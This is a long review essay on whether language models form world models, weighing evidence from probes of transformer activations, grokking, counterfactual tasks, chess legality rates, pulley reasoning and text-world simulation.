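Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in small transformers. Most language models are transformers, which are networks that pass each token through a series of layers. At each position, the network can also use the activations for all earlier tokens. The residual stream is the list of activations that each layer reads from and adds to.

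Shai and colleagues began with the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and prints the letters A, B and C. Each state has its own letter, which it prints about 77 percent of the time, and after each letter the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9. A belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. At each corner one state is certain, and at the centre all three are equally likely. Each new letter moves the point. Shai and colleagues calculated the points for all possible sequences and found that they form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller and smaller copies of itself, so they knew what shape to expect before they looked inside any network.

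They trained a transformer with four layers and 64 activations per position to predict the next letter, and gave it no information about the hidden states. Then they ran it on every possible sequence that would fit in its window of ten tokens and used linear regression, a simple kind of linear probe, to estimate the three probabilities from the activations:

belief ≈ W × activations + c

Here W is a table of weights and c is a list of three constants, both chosen to minimize the errors. The fractal appeared when the researchers plotted the estimates.

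A regression from 64 numbers might be flexible enough to draw almost any shape, so the researchers ran several controls. The pattern developed gradually during training, and it remained when they fitted the regression on 20 percent of the data and plotted the other 80 percent. When they assigned the belief states to the wrong sequences, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

However, Mess3 is a weaker test than it appears, because the next-letter probabilities determine the belief state. A network that predicts the next letter well must have those probabilities somewhere near its output, so finding the fractal there doesn't show that the network represents anything more.

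A second process prints two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same, and then starts again. The first bit of each group of three doesn't affect the odds for the second, so a predictor that kept only those odds would lose information it needs to predict the third. An observer who doesn't know where the groups begin can pass through 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next bit.

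The transformer gave such states different representations. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be perfect), but matched differences in next-token odds much less closely (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the full set of belief states, but a probe could recover them from all the layers together.

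This is good evidence that training on the next token can produce structure that concerns more than the next token. The researchers showed that belief states can be read from the network's activations, but they did not intervene on the activations, so they did not show that the network uses those states. They also say they did not test whether the network carries out anything like the updating rule.

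### Why keep what the next token doesn't need?

Shai and colleagues explain their second result by the loss on later tokens. If the network discarded a difference that has no effect on the next token, it would predict worse when that difference began to matter. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries all its information forward in a single summary. Mathematicians have proved that, for the best possible prediction, this summary must contain all the information from the past that helps predict any part of the future.

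A transformer can look at the first bit again when it needs it, so it has no built-in pressure to compress the past into one compact summary. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) notes this and adds a second training objective to create that pressure. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers much less obvious. They also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the two-bit task perfectly, but its belief states do not appear in the linear form found in the trained network. Minimizing the loss therefore does not require that form, and it took experiments to show that training produced it.

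Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced how training creates such structure. They distinguish three ways training can shape what a transformer computes at a given position. *Direct learning* adjusts the weights to reduce the error in predicting the next token. *Pre-caching* adjusts them to reduce errors in predicting tokens further on, since later positions can use what was computed at this one. *Circuit sharing* occurs because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position also runs at others where it doesn't help.

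In one test, the first half of each text consisted of random tokens, and the second half repeated the tokens that had appeared most often in the first. A running tally of token counts doesn't help a network predict the first half, because random tokens can't be predicted. The researchers trained networks with pre-caching blocked, with circuit sharing blocked, and with both blocked. A probe had the most trouble reading the tally from the networks with both blocked.

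In tiny language models trained on simple children's stories, blocking pre-caching, or preparation for later tokens, raised the loss substantially, from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes could read each word's grammatical role about as well as before. Pre-caching evidently matters for stories, but not for simple grammar. In a network trained on the board game Othello, probes could recover the state of even the squares that had no bearing on the next legal move, though less accurately than the squares that did. Training a model to predict the next token can thus lead it to represent things that don't matter yet, but it is likely to represent most accurately what matters immediately.

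Even a perfect next-token predictor may be unable to predict its own future internal states accurately without text to read. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves this with a constructed example. The hidden state has one part that determines the next token and another that drifts at random and never affects the output. The network predicts perfectly when it reads real text, but when it has to work out its own future hidden states instead, the error in the drifting part grows with every step. Kenneth Craik wanted a mental model to let an organism try out actions before taking them, and low loss on existing text doesn't guarantee that ability.

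### From coins to ordinary language

The processes that Shai and colleagues used had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For ordinary text, nobody can write down the hidden states, let alone calculate the ideal beliefs about them. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) avoided this problem by adding a hidden state to text that otherwise looks normal. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions at each token, which slightly changed its choice of words. The directions formed a ring. At each token, the direction had a 95 percent chance of staying the same, and otherwise it moved to a neighbour.

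Jerpelea then trained a smaller network from scratch on about 102 million tokens of this text. A probe identified the current direction from the network's activations 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. An ideal observer that knew the ring and the exact probabilities behind every word was right 76.2 percent of the time. The probe's estimates accounted for about half of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs (R² = 0.49).

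Much of this accuracy doesn't require knowing the rules of the ring. Jerpelea trained another network on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, and tested it on the same documents as the first. Its R² was 0.41, which is 0.08 lower. The difference seems to come from the first network having learned which directions follow which, because the two networks did equally well on the part of each document before the first change, where that knowledge doesn't help. The effect is modest, but each token carried only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the hidden direction, and the network had to detect it among everything else that varies in written English.

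Large pretrained models show something similar for at least one simple kind of hidden state. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports smooth, curved surfaces in their activations that correspond to different beliefs about the average and spread of a distribution. When the distribution changed partway through the input, the activations moved to a new position on the surface over multiple tokens.

### Limits of the argument

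An ideal predictor of text models the process that produces the text, including the people who write it. If most writers believe that goldfish forget everything within seconds, the best prediction for the next article about goldfish repeats the mistake. The predictor needs an accurate model of what people believe about goldfish, and knowing how the fish behave helps only with articles by the few writers who have checked. This is compatible with Sutskever's view, because he includes people's hopes, dreams and motivations in what a network learns. But it means that low loss does not directly measure how accurately a network represents the physical world.

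The mathematics also describes the best possible prediction, which real networks don't achieve. For some processes, the proof that a network can tell all the states apart holds only if its predictions are exact, so a network whose predictions are almost exact might not be able to.

A network's capacity also limits how much of a belief state it can store. If the detective novel has twenty characters, each in one of three rooms, there are 3²⁰ possible arrangements, so a complete belief state consists of about 3.5 billion probabilities, one for each arrangement. Shai and colleagues concede that for ordinary language, and even for board games, a full belief state would not fit into the network's activations. The network would have to store a compressed version, and the theory doesn't yet determine what it would leave out.

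A predictor could instead keep separate beliefs about each character, which would take only 40 numbers, two per character. It would then lose the links between them, such as the knowledge that the colonel and the cook were in the same room, whichever room that was. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers learn factored representations* that transformers tend to divide their beliefs this way. They trained networks on five hidden processes at once, with each token combining the outputs of all five. A complete joint belief would vary in 242 dimensions, but the activations came to vary in about 10, which is what separate beliefs require. Separate beliefs lost no information here because the processes were independent. When the researchers linked the processes, the networks still began with separate beliefs, which made their predictions less accurate, and added the links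 only later in training. This inductive bias makes it more plausible that a network could represent a complicated world, but it also suggests that the network learns the connections between things last, and the solution to a detective novel usually depends on those connections.

Rare skills are perhaps the most serious difficulty, since the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on the position in a chess game, and that knowing the position saves 2 nats there, for example by raising the probability of the actual move from 0.10 to 0.74. The average loss then falls by

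2 / 10,000 = 0.0002 nats

By comparison, adding Infini-gram's counts to the predictions of Llama 2 70B lowered its loss by about 0.17 nats, as much as 850 skills of this kind would. A network could therefore have an excellent average loss without tracking where the chess pieces are. Simpler rules, such as common replies to common moves, could also provide most of the benefit. If they saved 1.5 of the 2 nats, tracking the position exactly would lower the average loss by only another 0.00005 nats.

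Training can teach a network a skill even if the skill improves its predictions only slightly on average. In a training run of 15.1 trillion tokens, like that of the largest K2-Horizon model, a skill that helps predict one token in 10,000 has about 1.5 billion examples. Rofin and colleagues cite a theory by Michaud and others that networks learn increasingly rare skills as they grow and train for longer. If the theory is right, larger networks should have real models of more subjects, but a network of any size will still rely on heuristics for some.

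The argument also does not imply that a network will use its model of the world well when it learns something new, because the loss rewards information only when it helps prediction. Sutskever later pointed to this gap in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, where he said that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". A network might follow the position in a chess game accurately and still need far more examples than a person would to learn a variant in which one piece moves differently.

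## The case that having a world model is a matter of degree

A network might track the pieces in a chess game exactly and still rely on familiar phrases when it writes about tax law, if tax law is so rare in the training text that modelling it would barely lower the loss. Some researchers expect this unevenness everywhere. They think training usually produces something between a table of frequencies and a compact model, and that whether a network has a world model can depend on the subject.

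### Mitchell's criteria

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell takes four requirements for a world model from earlier definitions. It must capture something causal about the world. It must be abstract or compressed, and so more than a large set of statistical associations. The system must be able to use it without much work, and it must be relevant to the tasks the system performs.

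A system can meet these requirements to different degrees. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell applies them to a small network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. When researchers changed the network's internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed to match, so she accepts that the record is causal and relevant. But she thinks nobody has shown that it is abstract or easy to use, because the network may compute it from a "bag of heuristics" tied to this one version of the game. In her view, a record computed that way would resemble Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets by adding circles to circles, and she expects it could not easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

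The word "causal" has two meanings here. Mitchell's definition requires a model to capture causes in the world, such as the rule that a new disc flips the opposing discs it encloses. The experiment shows that the network's record of the board affects its output. A network could pass that test without representing the flipping rule.

In February 2025, she concluded that claims of abstract world models in large language models "are not yet supported by strong evidence". But she placed some of the models' abilities on Jacob Andreas's scale. The numbers that represent place names can form something like a map, and keeping track of who is doing what in a story resembles an orrery. She knew of little evidence for anything like a simulator.

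Mitchell also suggests why people might rely more on abstract models than networks do. People have limited working memory, processing speed and energy, and their surroundings keep changing, so they can't get by on an enormous number of specific rules. A network with billions of weights has much more room for such rules.

### Where statistics end

ws27a, who proposed the unlimited n-gram table, also thinks that there is "a continuum of some sort" between such tables and world models. An n-gram model is rather like a network with very few adjustable numbers. If someone keeps adding more, at what point does a world model appear? Even the simple word representations of earlier decades placed names in patterns that resembled geographical maps, so ws27a finds it unsurprising that much larger networks model the world, and sees no obvious place to draw a line.

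Two things can differ without a sharp line between them, as day and night do. In reply to ws27a, Neel Nanda described a world model as "an actual algorithm, with causal links and moving parts", which generalises differently from a table.

The example of drivers wandering a city illustrates this difference. Suppose one network stores every possible route of up to thirty moves, while another counts the blocks travelled north and east and looks up the open streets on a map. They predict equally well on routes of up to thirty moves. On a route of sixty moves, the first network has no matching entry. If it uses only the last thirty moves, it loses the starting corner and may not be able to determine where the car is. The second network predicts as well as it did on shorter routes.

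A trained network can also contain both a table and a rule. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe an experiment by Nanda and others on a small transformer that learned to add numbers when the count returns to 0 after 112, so that 55 + 71 = 126 − 113 = 13. The network soon gave the right answer to every sum in its training data but did badly on new ones, as a memorised table would. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

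The researchers worked out the rule it had learned. The network treated each number as an angle, combined the angles for the two numbers a and b, and gave each possible answer c a score that depended on

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k is a whole number that sets how quickly the angle turns. The cosine is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer. With k = 1, however, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. With k = 20, that neighbour scores only 0.44, but an answer that is off by 17 scores 0.998. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the correct answer, 1.44 for the neighbour and 1.58 for the answer that is off by 17. The network combined five values of k, which made the correct answer stand out clearly.

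The researchers switched off parts of the network at different stages of training and found that the rule had developed gradually alongside the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only when training removed what the network had memorised. This supports both sides of the exchange, because the change inside the network was gradual, as ws27a would expect, but only the rule could handle new sums. The network learned to generalise only when training penalised large weights, a penalty that favours simple solutions. This fits Mitchell's suggestion that constraints encourage abstraction, though the result comes only from a toy network.

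### Grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that "does it understand?" needs more than a yes or no answer, and they distinguish three grades of understanding. *Conceptual understanding* means that a network connects different descriptions of the same thing, for example by responding the same way to "Golden Gate Bridge" and "the orange bridge in San Francisco". *State-of-the-world understanding* means that it links these concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, or tracks a changing situation, such as a game board. *Principled understanding* means that it has a compact procedure that produces many facts, such as the rule for addition.

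Keeping track of a game board is close to having an encoded state. The addition rule is more like a coherent model, because it treats 55 + 71 and 60 + 66 alike. But none of the three grades requires a transferable model. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish "crystallized" understanding, in which training has fixed a principle in the weights, from "fluid" understanding, which means working out a new principle from a few examples. They judged the models of 2025 to be weaker at the fluid kind.

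A network can easily reach the degree of world modeling that requires only stored facts. A stored link from Marie Curie to "physicist" is an entry in a table, although the table connects concepts instead of strings of words. The link would help the network answer many wordings of a question about Curie's profession, but not a question about how radium decays.

Several mechanisms often work on the same task at once, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates the answer at around 92, others work out its last digit, 5, and its last two digits, 95, and together they give 95. A worse mechanism can also override a better one. Researchers have found parts of language models that process the logical form of an argument correctly, but the models are still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as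 "all apples are vegetations".

Merullo and others, whose work Beckmann and Queloz also describe, provide more systematic evidence. They measured how much a network's average loss rose when they slightly changed different parts of its weights. Changing a part that many inputs use raises the average a lot, while changing a part that matters only for particular inputs hardly affects it. When the researchers removed the more specialised parts, the model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it mostly kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text in front of it. This is good evidence that one network can contain quite different kinds of mechanism, but it doesn't show whether the remaining parts include a world model or just heuristics that apply very widely.

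Simple statistics account for much of what language models do. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 training snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Three simple measures explained up to 98 percent of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how closely its meaning relates to the context. The figure was highest when predictions most closely followed word frequency, but it stayed above 50 percent in every snapshot.

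These results describe behaviour, and a network with a perfect world model would also give common words high probabilities where people use them. The variation that the three measures don't explain may also include the cases that matter most here, such as rare tokens that depend on the position in a chess game.

### Minimal and demanding definitions

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026) use a fairly undemanding definition of a world model: a representation that preserves the structure of things in the system's environment and that the system relies on to succeed at its task. They think the Othello network meets this definition, because its activations mirror the board and its legal moves depend on them. They call it "more controversial" whether large language models do the same for real-world structures.

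They then consider two ways to make the definition stricter. The first requires the representation to respect the structure of the whole domain, which is close to what a coherent model does. They doubt that the Othello network meets this requirement, because of the evidence that it uses heuristics. The second requires that the system can use the model "offline" to try out possible futures, as Kenneth Craik wanted. They know of no evidence that the Othello network does this, but they cite work on a chess network that looks several moves ahead and on language models that plan moves in text-based games. People who agree about the experiments can therefore disagree about whether a network has a world model, because they define the term differently.

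A world model may also cover only part of the world. *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026) argues that language models acquire part of the model that people already have, because people's sentences are mostly about the world. People also learn from others about places they have never visited. The paper cites a test in which language models predicted the results of neuroscience studies with 81.4 percent accuracy, compared with 63.4 percent for human experts, and it assumes that similar behaviour in similar environments points to similar internal models. But the test doesn't establish how the models made their predictions, and a gap of 18 percentage points fits poorly with a claim of similarity.

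### Could this view be wrong?

Almost no single experiment can refute the claim that a language model has a world model to some degree. If a probe finds the state, a proponent can say the network is further along the scale, and if the probe fails, that it is less far along. ws27a's forecast that language models will always eventually suggest an illegal chess move is similarly hard to refute, since even a thousand games without one would be consistent with it.

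The view that having a world model is a matter of degree combines two claims. The first is that the term "world model" has no sharp boundary, which could be true even if every language model were a lookup table. The second is that networks mix general procedures, local rules and stored text in proportions that vary by subject. Experiments can refute the second claim, provided that researchers decide in advance how to measure the degree.

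Millière and Buckner describe one possible basis for a measure. On their account, a network implements a procedure to the extent that changing a quantity in the procedure has the same effect as changing the matching activations. In the city example, researchers could alter the network's activations 1,000 times, each time to encode a different corner, and count how often the predicted streets are the ones open at the new corner. A score of 600 would then measure the degree to which the network implements the procedure.

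The view also needs to predict where the scores will be high. Suppose that 95 percent of the training routes stay in the city centre. Errors in the centre contribute more to the loss, so the network should have a more coherent map of the centre than of the suburbs. Similarly, a language model should keep better track of situations that its training text describes often. Similar scores for common and rare subjects would count against the view. If every subject scored either close to zero or close to perfect, a network could still have a model of some subjects and not others, but having a model of any one subject would not be a matter of degree. And if networks with an encoded state always had a coherent and transferable model too, there would be much less need for separate grades.

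### What each view predicts

Sceptics disagree with each other, and the argument from accurate prediction strictly applies only to an ideal predictor. The table therefore gives a version of each view that is specific enough for experiments to count against it.

| View | What text shows | Encoded state in game models | Encoded state in text models | Coherence | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
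| Prediction can produce deep text without a world model | Little about the mechanism, since stored text, local rules and the reader's own contribution can explain the depth | Probes find little beyond the list of moves, or changing what they read does not change the predicted moves | Probes find associations between words, but no state that affects the output | Predictions often differ after histories that lead to the same state, especially unfamiliar ones | The network learns new tasks from surface patterns, even when it predicted the original data well |
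| Accurate prediction requires a world model | Correct answers to new questions are strong evidence of a world model | Probes can read the board, and the network uses it, more accurately as the loss falls | The network encodes and uses the state in more subjects as models improve | Contradictions disappear as predictions approach the best possible | In the strong version, the network applies the rules it has learned to new tasks; low loss alone does not guarantee this |
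| Having a world model is a matter of degree | Some evidence, which is stronger for unfamiliar questions with checkable answers | Probes can read the board, and the network uses it, but less accurately where it matters little for prediction | Clear for common and simple situations, weak or absent for rare and complicated ones | Partial, and higher for situations that are common in the training data | Works for some closely related tasks and fails more often as tasks become less familiar |

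## What the text alone can show

A language model's answer is good evidence of a world model only if the model would be much more likely to give that answer with a world model of the subject than with only stored text and local rules. People with different views about language models can disagree about what the same answer proves, largely because they estimate these two probabilities differently.

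### Weighing an answer

Suppose someone is undecided and gives a probability of 0.5 to the model having at least an encoded state. Let p₁ be the probability of the answer if it does, and p₀ the probability if it doesn't. Bayes' rule, which revised the beliefs about the hidden coin, then gives

P(world model | answer) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A system with a world model might produce a wise-sounding aphorism about grief with probability 0.9, and a system without one with probability 0.8, since aphorisms are short and follow familiar patterns. If the probability that the system has a world model starts at 0.5, the aphorism raises it to 0.9 / 1.7, or about 0.53. Now suppose the user has just invented a change to the rules of a game, and the model correctly works out a consequence. If the probability of a correct answer is 0.8 with a world model and 0.05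 without one, the same starting probability of 0.5 rises to 0.8 / 0.85, or about 0.94.

Several aphorisms are not independent evidence, because a system that can produce one without a world model can probably produce the next one too. Even if they were independent, it would take about 24 of them to shift belief as much as that one answer.

Wrong answers are also evidence. With the same numbers, a system with a world model has a 0.2 probability of making a mistake under the changed rules, and a system without one has a 0.95 probability, so a mistake lowers belief in a world model to about 0.17. If the question were so hard that a system with a world model would get it wrong 80 percent of the time, a mistake would lower that belief only to about 0.46.

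In practice, p₀ is hard to estimate. Nobody knows how much a very large collection of local rules can do, so sceptics and their opponents can assign very different values to p₀. A well-designed test makes p₀ small by removing the ways to succeed without a world model.

### How little it takes to sound deep

Readers' impressions are a poor test, because people find depth in sentences that have no thought behind them. In *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2015), the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked students to rate how profound they found sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", which websites had assembled at random from impressive words. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound". About a quarter of the students gave the sentences an average of 3 or more.

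Language models write much better than those websites did. In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry*, Porter and Machery (2024) mixed poems by well-known poets with imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. Readers, most of whom were not poetry experts, identified the source correctly 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Other readers gave the imitations higher average ratings for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. These results support the part of the "stochastic parrots" argument that concerns readers, though they don't prove that the imitations were empty. They are also a reason to put p₀ high for any text judged only by how it feels to read.

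### Familiar tasks with altered rules

If someone changes the rules of a familiar task, stored answers become wrong, while a general method still works. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *Reasoning or Reciting?* to test language models, changing a condition in each of eleven tasks the models were good at. For example, they asked for sums in base 9, which has no digit 9, so that 45 + 27 is 73 instead of 72. They also described a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and asked about chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

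A model might fail such a test because it misunderstood the new rule, so the researchers also asked simpler questions, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). GPT-4, usually the strongest of the four models, mostly passed these checks but still did much worse under the altered rules. In arithmetic, some models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

All the models added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. A general method of addition would work about equally well in all of them. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it. Still, the models beat chance on most of the altered tasks, and models that did well under the usual rules tended to do well under the new ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that reciting and reasoning can coexist, which fits the view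 that having a world model is a matter of degree.

The altered task can also be harder in itself. A musician who knows a melody in its usual key may first recall it in that key and then move each note to the new one. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from this extra step.

Those models are from 2023, and later ones can handle many simple changes. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reports that some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were nearly perfect at predicting what a program would do after a direct change. The same models were right less than half the time when they first had to infer something hidden from what the program had already done. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) put open-ended "what if" questions to six leading models. Even GPT-5.5, one of the two strongest, drifted away from the premise in 14.5 percent of cases and left gaps in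 the chain of causes in 49.3 percent. All six did better on scientific and technical questions, where the mechanisms are more stable.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) varied how familiar chess positions were while keeping the rules the same, in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. They used 500 positions that had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, 500 reached by ten random moves from each side, and 500 with the pieces placed at random. With reasoning set as low as possible, Gemini 3 Flash suggested illegal moves in 0.2 percent of the common positions, 8.2 percent of those reached by random moves and 51.6 percent of those with randomly placed pieces. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2, 17.0 and 72.0 percent. How a bishop moves doesn't depend on how common the position is, so this is good evidence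 that, without written reasoning, the models relied partly on familiar patterns.

An illegal move doesn't always mean that a model has lost track of the board. Pleiss and colleagues counted unreadable answers as illegal moves, and 14.4 percent of Claude's answers were unreadable. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), 62.1 percent of faulty replies failed to give a usable command, and the other 37.9 percent were illegal moves. Some models chose an illegal move even after receiving a list of the legal ones, which has more to do with using the list than with tracking the board.

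### Pulleys that lift nothing

In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) used a test from psychological research on how people imagine machines. They gave four models from 2023 and 2024 the computer code for diagrams of pulley systems and asked for each system's mechanical advantage, which is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. The answer was always a whole number from 1 to 5.

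The models were right 23 to 26 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Their estimates mostly followed the number of pulleys, even though the researchers had added some that only changed the direction of the rope. Counting pulleys is a useful heuristic because systems with more pulleys usually have a higher mechanical advantage, but it ignores how the parts work together.

In a second study, the models compared each working system with a jumble of the same number of parts and had to say which had the greater mechanical advantage. They chose the working system 80.7 percent of the time. This may be evidence that they represented how the parts were connected, but their explanations were often wrong. In one example, GPT-4 chose correctly but said the working system had more pulleys, when both had three.

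The third study replaced the jumble with a system whose parts were neatly connected but transferred no force to the weight. The two models still available for testing were right 50.8 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Their earlier success therefore probably came from detecting which diagram was jumbled.

In *LLMs have "mental" models*, a shorter version presented at a conference the same year, Robertson and Wolff covered only the first two studies and concluded more confidently that the models had internal models of the pulleys. The third study weakened that conclusion by showing that p₀ for the second test was much higher than it had seemed. Newer models might pass the third test, but researchers would then have to ask whether the models had relied on any simpler cue left in the diagrams.

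### Predicting what an action does

A more direct test is to have a model predict what will happen next in a changing situation. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models in five text-only environments, including a simulated household, a science laboratory, an adventure game and an online shop. An agent types an action, such as opening a drawer, and the environment returns a description of the result, which the models were asked to predict.

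Without any examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the household environment's exact reply 64.7 percent of the time. Three examples raised its score to 77.0 percent and GPT-5's from 35.1 to 67.1 percent. Three examples can't supply everything about drawers, lamps and fridges, so the models must already have contained a good deal of information about them. Part of the gain may have come from learning the environment's style, because a reply with the right content in different words counted as wrong.

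The researchers then fine-tuned a small base model with about seven billion weights on 40,000 recorded sessions from the household. The tuned model predicted 99.9 percent of replies exactly in the household and 98.6 percent in the laboratory, but only 79.1 percent in the shop, where a search can return almost anything.

Small errors can accumulate over many steps, so in a longer test an agent carried out a whole task inside the small model's predicted world. The researchers then repeated its actions in the real environment and divided its success rate there by that of agents that had worked in the real environment from the start. The ratio averaged 0.96 for the household, 0.91 for the laboratory and 0.67 for the shop. When the researchers began the shop sessions with real search results, the ratio for one agent rose from 0.56 to almost 1. The model had predicted the consequences of the agent's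 actions well enough but couldn't predict which products the shop stocked.

The household model also worked with new room layouts and new types of room, so it had not just memorised the ones in its training data. This is much stronger evidence than an aphorism, because the model had to keep track of a changing situation over many steps. We would expect this result from a coherent model of the household, but a large set of rules that apply in any room, such as "opening a drawer reveals its contents", might do nearly as well. Li, Wang and colleagues tested the model's predictions but did not examine its activations.

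### One right answer or sixteen

A single good answer may also be lucky. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question several times. The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

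A coherent world model should give equivalent answers to equivalent questions, so this inconsistency is some evidence against one. But small error rates add up quickly. A system that gets each question right with probability 0.97, independently of the others, gets ten in a row right only 74 percent of the time, and sixteen in a row 61 percent. The best models also solved every group at least once in four tries, so they didn't lack the ability altogether.

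The exam's overall scores are limited evidence about text, because visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers and written reasoning helped much more on text questions than on image questions. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, so the failure rate is higher than it would be on easy tasks in general.

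### New mathematics

AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics in 2026. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it released hundreds of research manuscripts by an internal model. Kelly and colleagues also cite a computer-checkable proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

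These results rule out the idea that language models can only recite stored text. Nobody had written the proofs before, so even a complete table of everything people had written would not have contained them. The reader's contribution can't explain them either.

We can't tell from the results what kind of structure inside the network produced the proofs. One possibility is a compact model of the mathematical objects, which the network uses to work out what must be true of them. Another is a huge number of local rules about which step tends to help in which situation, combined with a long search that discards the steps that fail. A finished proof would look the same in either case, because it contains the steps that worked and leaves out how the network found them. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject for a system trained on text, because people can write down the rules that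 define its objects completely, which they can't do for physical things like bears and sticks.

Success in research mathematics doesn't always carry over to other tasks with exact rules. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra twelve puzzles about how a chess position could have arisen. The model failed in 22 of 24 attempts without tools and in 18 of 24 when it could run code. In one puzzle, it had to find a game of 45 single moves that led to a given position. It found one of 47 and concluded that 45 was impossible because a pawn blocked a bishop's path, but the bishop can pass before the pawn gets there.

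That mistake looks like a failure to imagine the events in a different order. But the puzzles are hard for people too, and Pricope chose most of them partly because Astra had failed them. A system with an accurate model of the board could easily fail them, so the failures only slightly lower the belief that Astra has such a model, like the very hard question in the calculation above. Astra's 47-move game was legal, which is some evidence that it could follow the position.

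### The forecast about illegal moves

ws27a predicted that language models would suggest fewer illegal moves in unfamiliar chess games with each version but would never stop suggesting them, because predicting words doesn't reward a network for learning a reliable procedure for chess. Later models provide a test of this forecast.

An independent leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, records how often each model's first attempt at a move is legal. The table's last column converts this rate into the average number of first attempts per illegal one. The figures are from November 2026.

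| Model | Games | Legal at first attempt | Attempts per illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 299 | 47.8% | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 118 | 99.6% | 250 |
| GPT-4 | 204 | 86.9% | 8 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 214 | 91.9% | 12 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 22 | 100.0% | none at this precision |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 61 | 99.5% | 200 |

So far ws27a has been right that illegal moves would become rarer without disappearing. GPT-5 with medium reasoning made no illegal moves, but it played only 22 games, and the newer GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attempts one. If each move has a 99.5 percent chance of being legal, the chance of getting through 40 moves without an illegal attempt is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82 percent.

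ws27a's conclusion from the forecast is less convincing. Human players also occasionally make illegal moves, and nobody concludes that they have no picture of the board. A mistake every 200 moves could come from a good but imperfect model of chess. It could also come from excellent heuristics, particularly since chessbenchllm shows the language model the current board at every turn, so it doesn't have to work out the position from the moves.

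GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is an exception to the gradual improvement that ws27a expected. It came out in 2023 and produces no written reasoning, yet it did about as well at chess as the best models of 2026. It also did far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model from the same family. The Instruct model continues whatever text it is given, so a list of chess moves is a natural input for it. Pretraining may have taught both models to play legal chess, and training for conversation may then have made the skill harder to elicit. However, OpenAI has not published enough about the two models to rule out other differences between them.

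### Training on outcomes

ws27a's argument was about systems that only predict words, but most of the models in the table have also had post-training. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, describes one important kind, reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model writes its own attempts at a task, a program checks the results, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. McGoldrick compares two chess programs. One predicts the move that a grandmaster would make, while the other has learned from its own games which moves win. Both output one move at a time, but it would be odd to call the second a predictor of grandmasters.

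If an impressive answer from a deployed chatbot reveals a world model, pretraining or later reinforcement learning may have built it. The answer therefore can't show what next-token prediction achieves by itself. Researchers have tried to find out whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or makes existing ones easier to reach.

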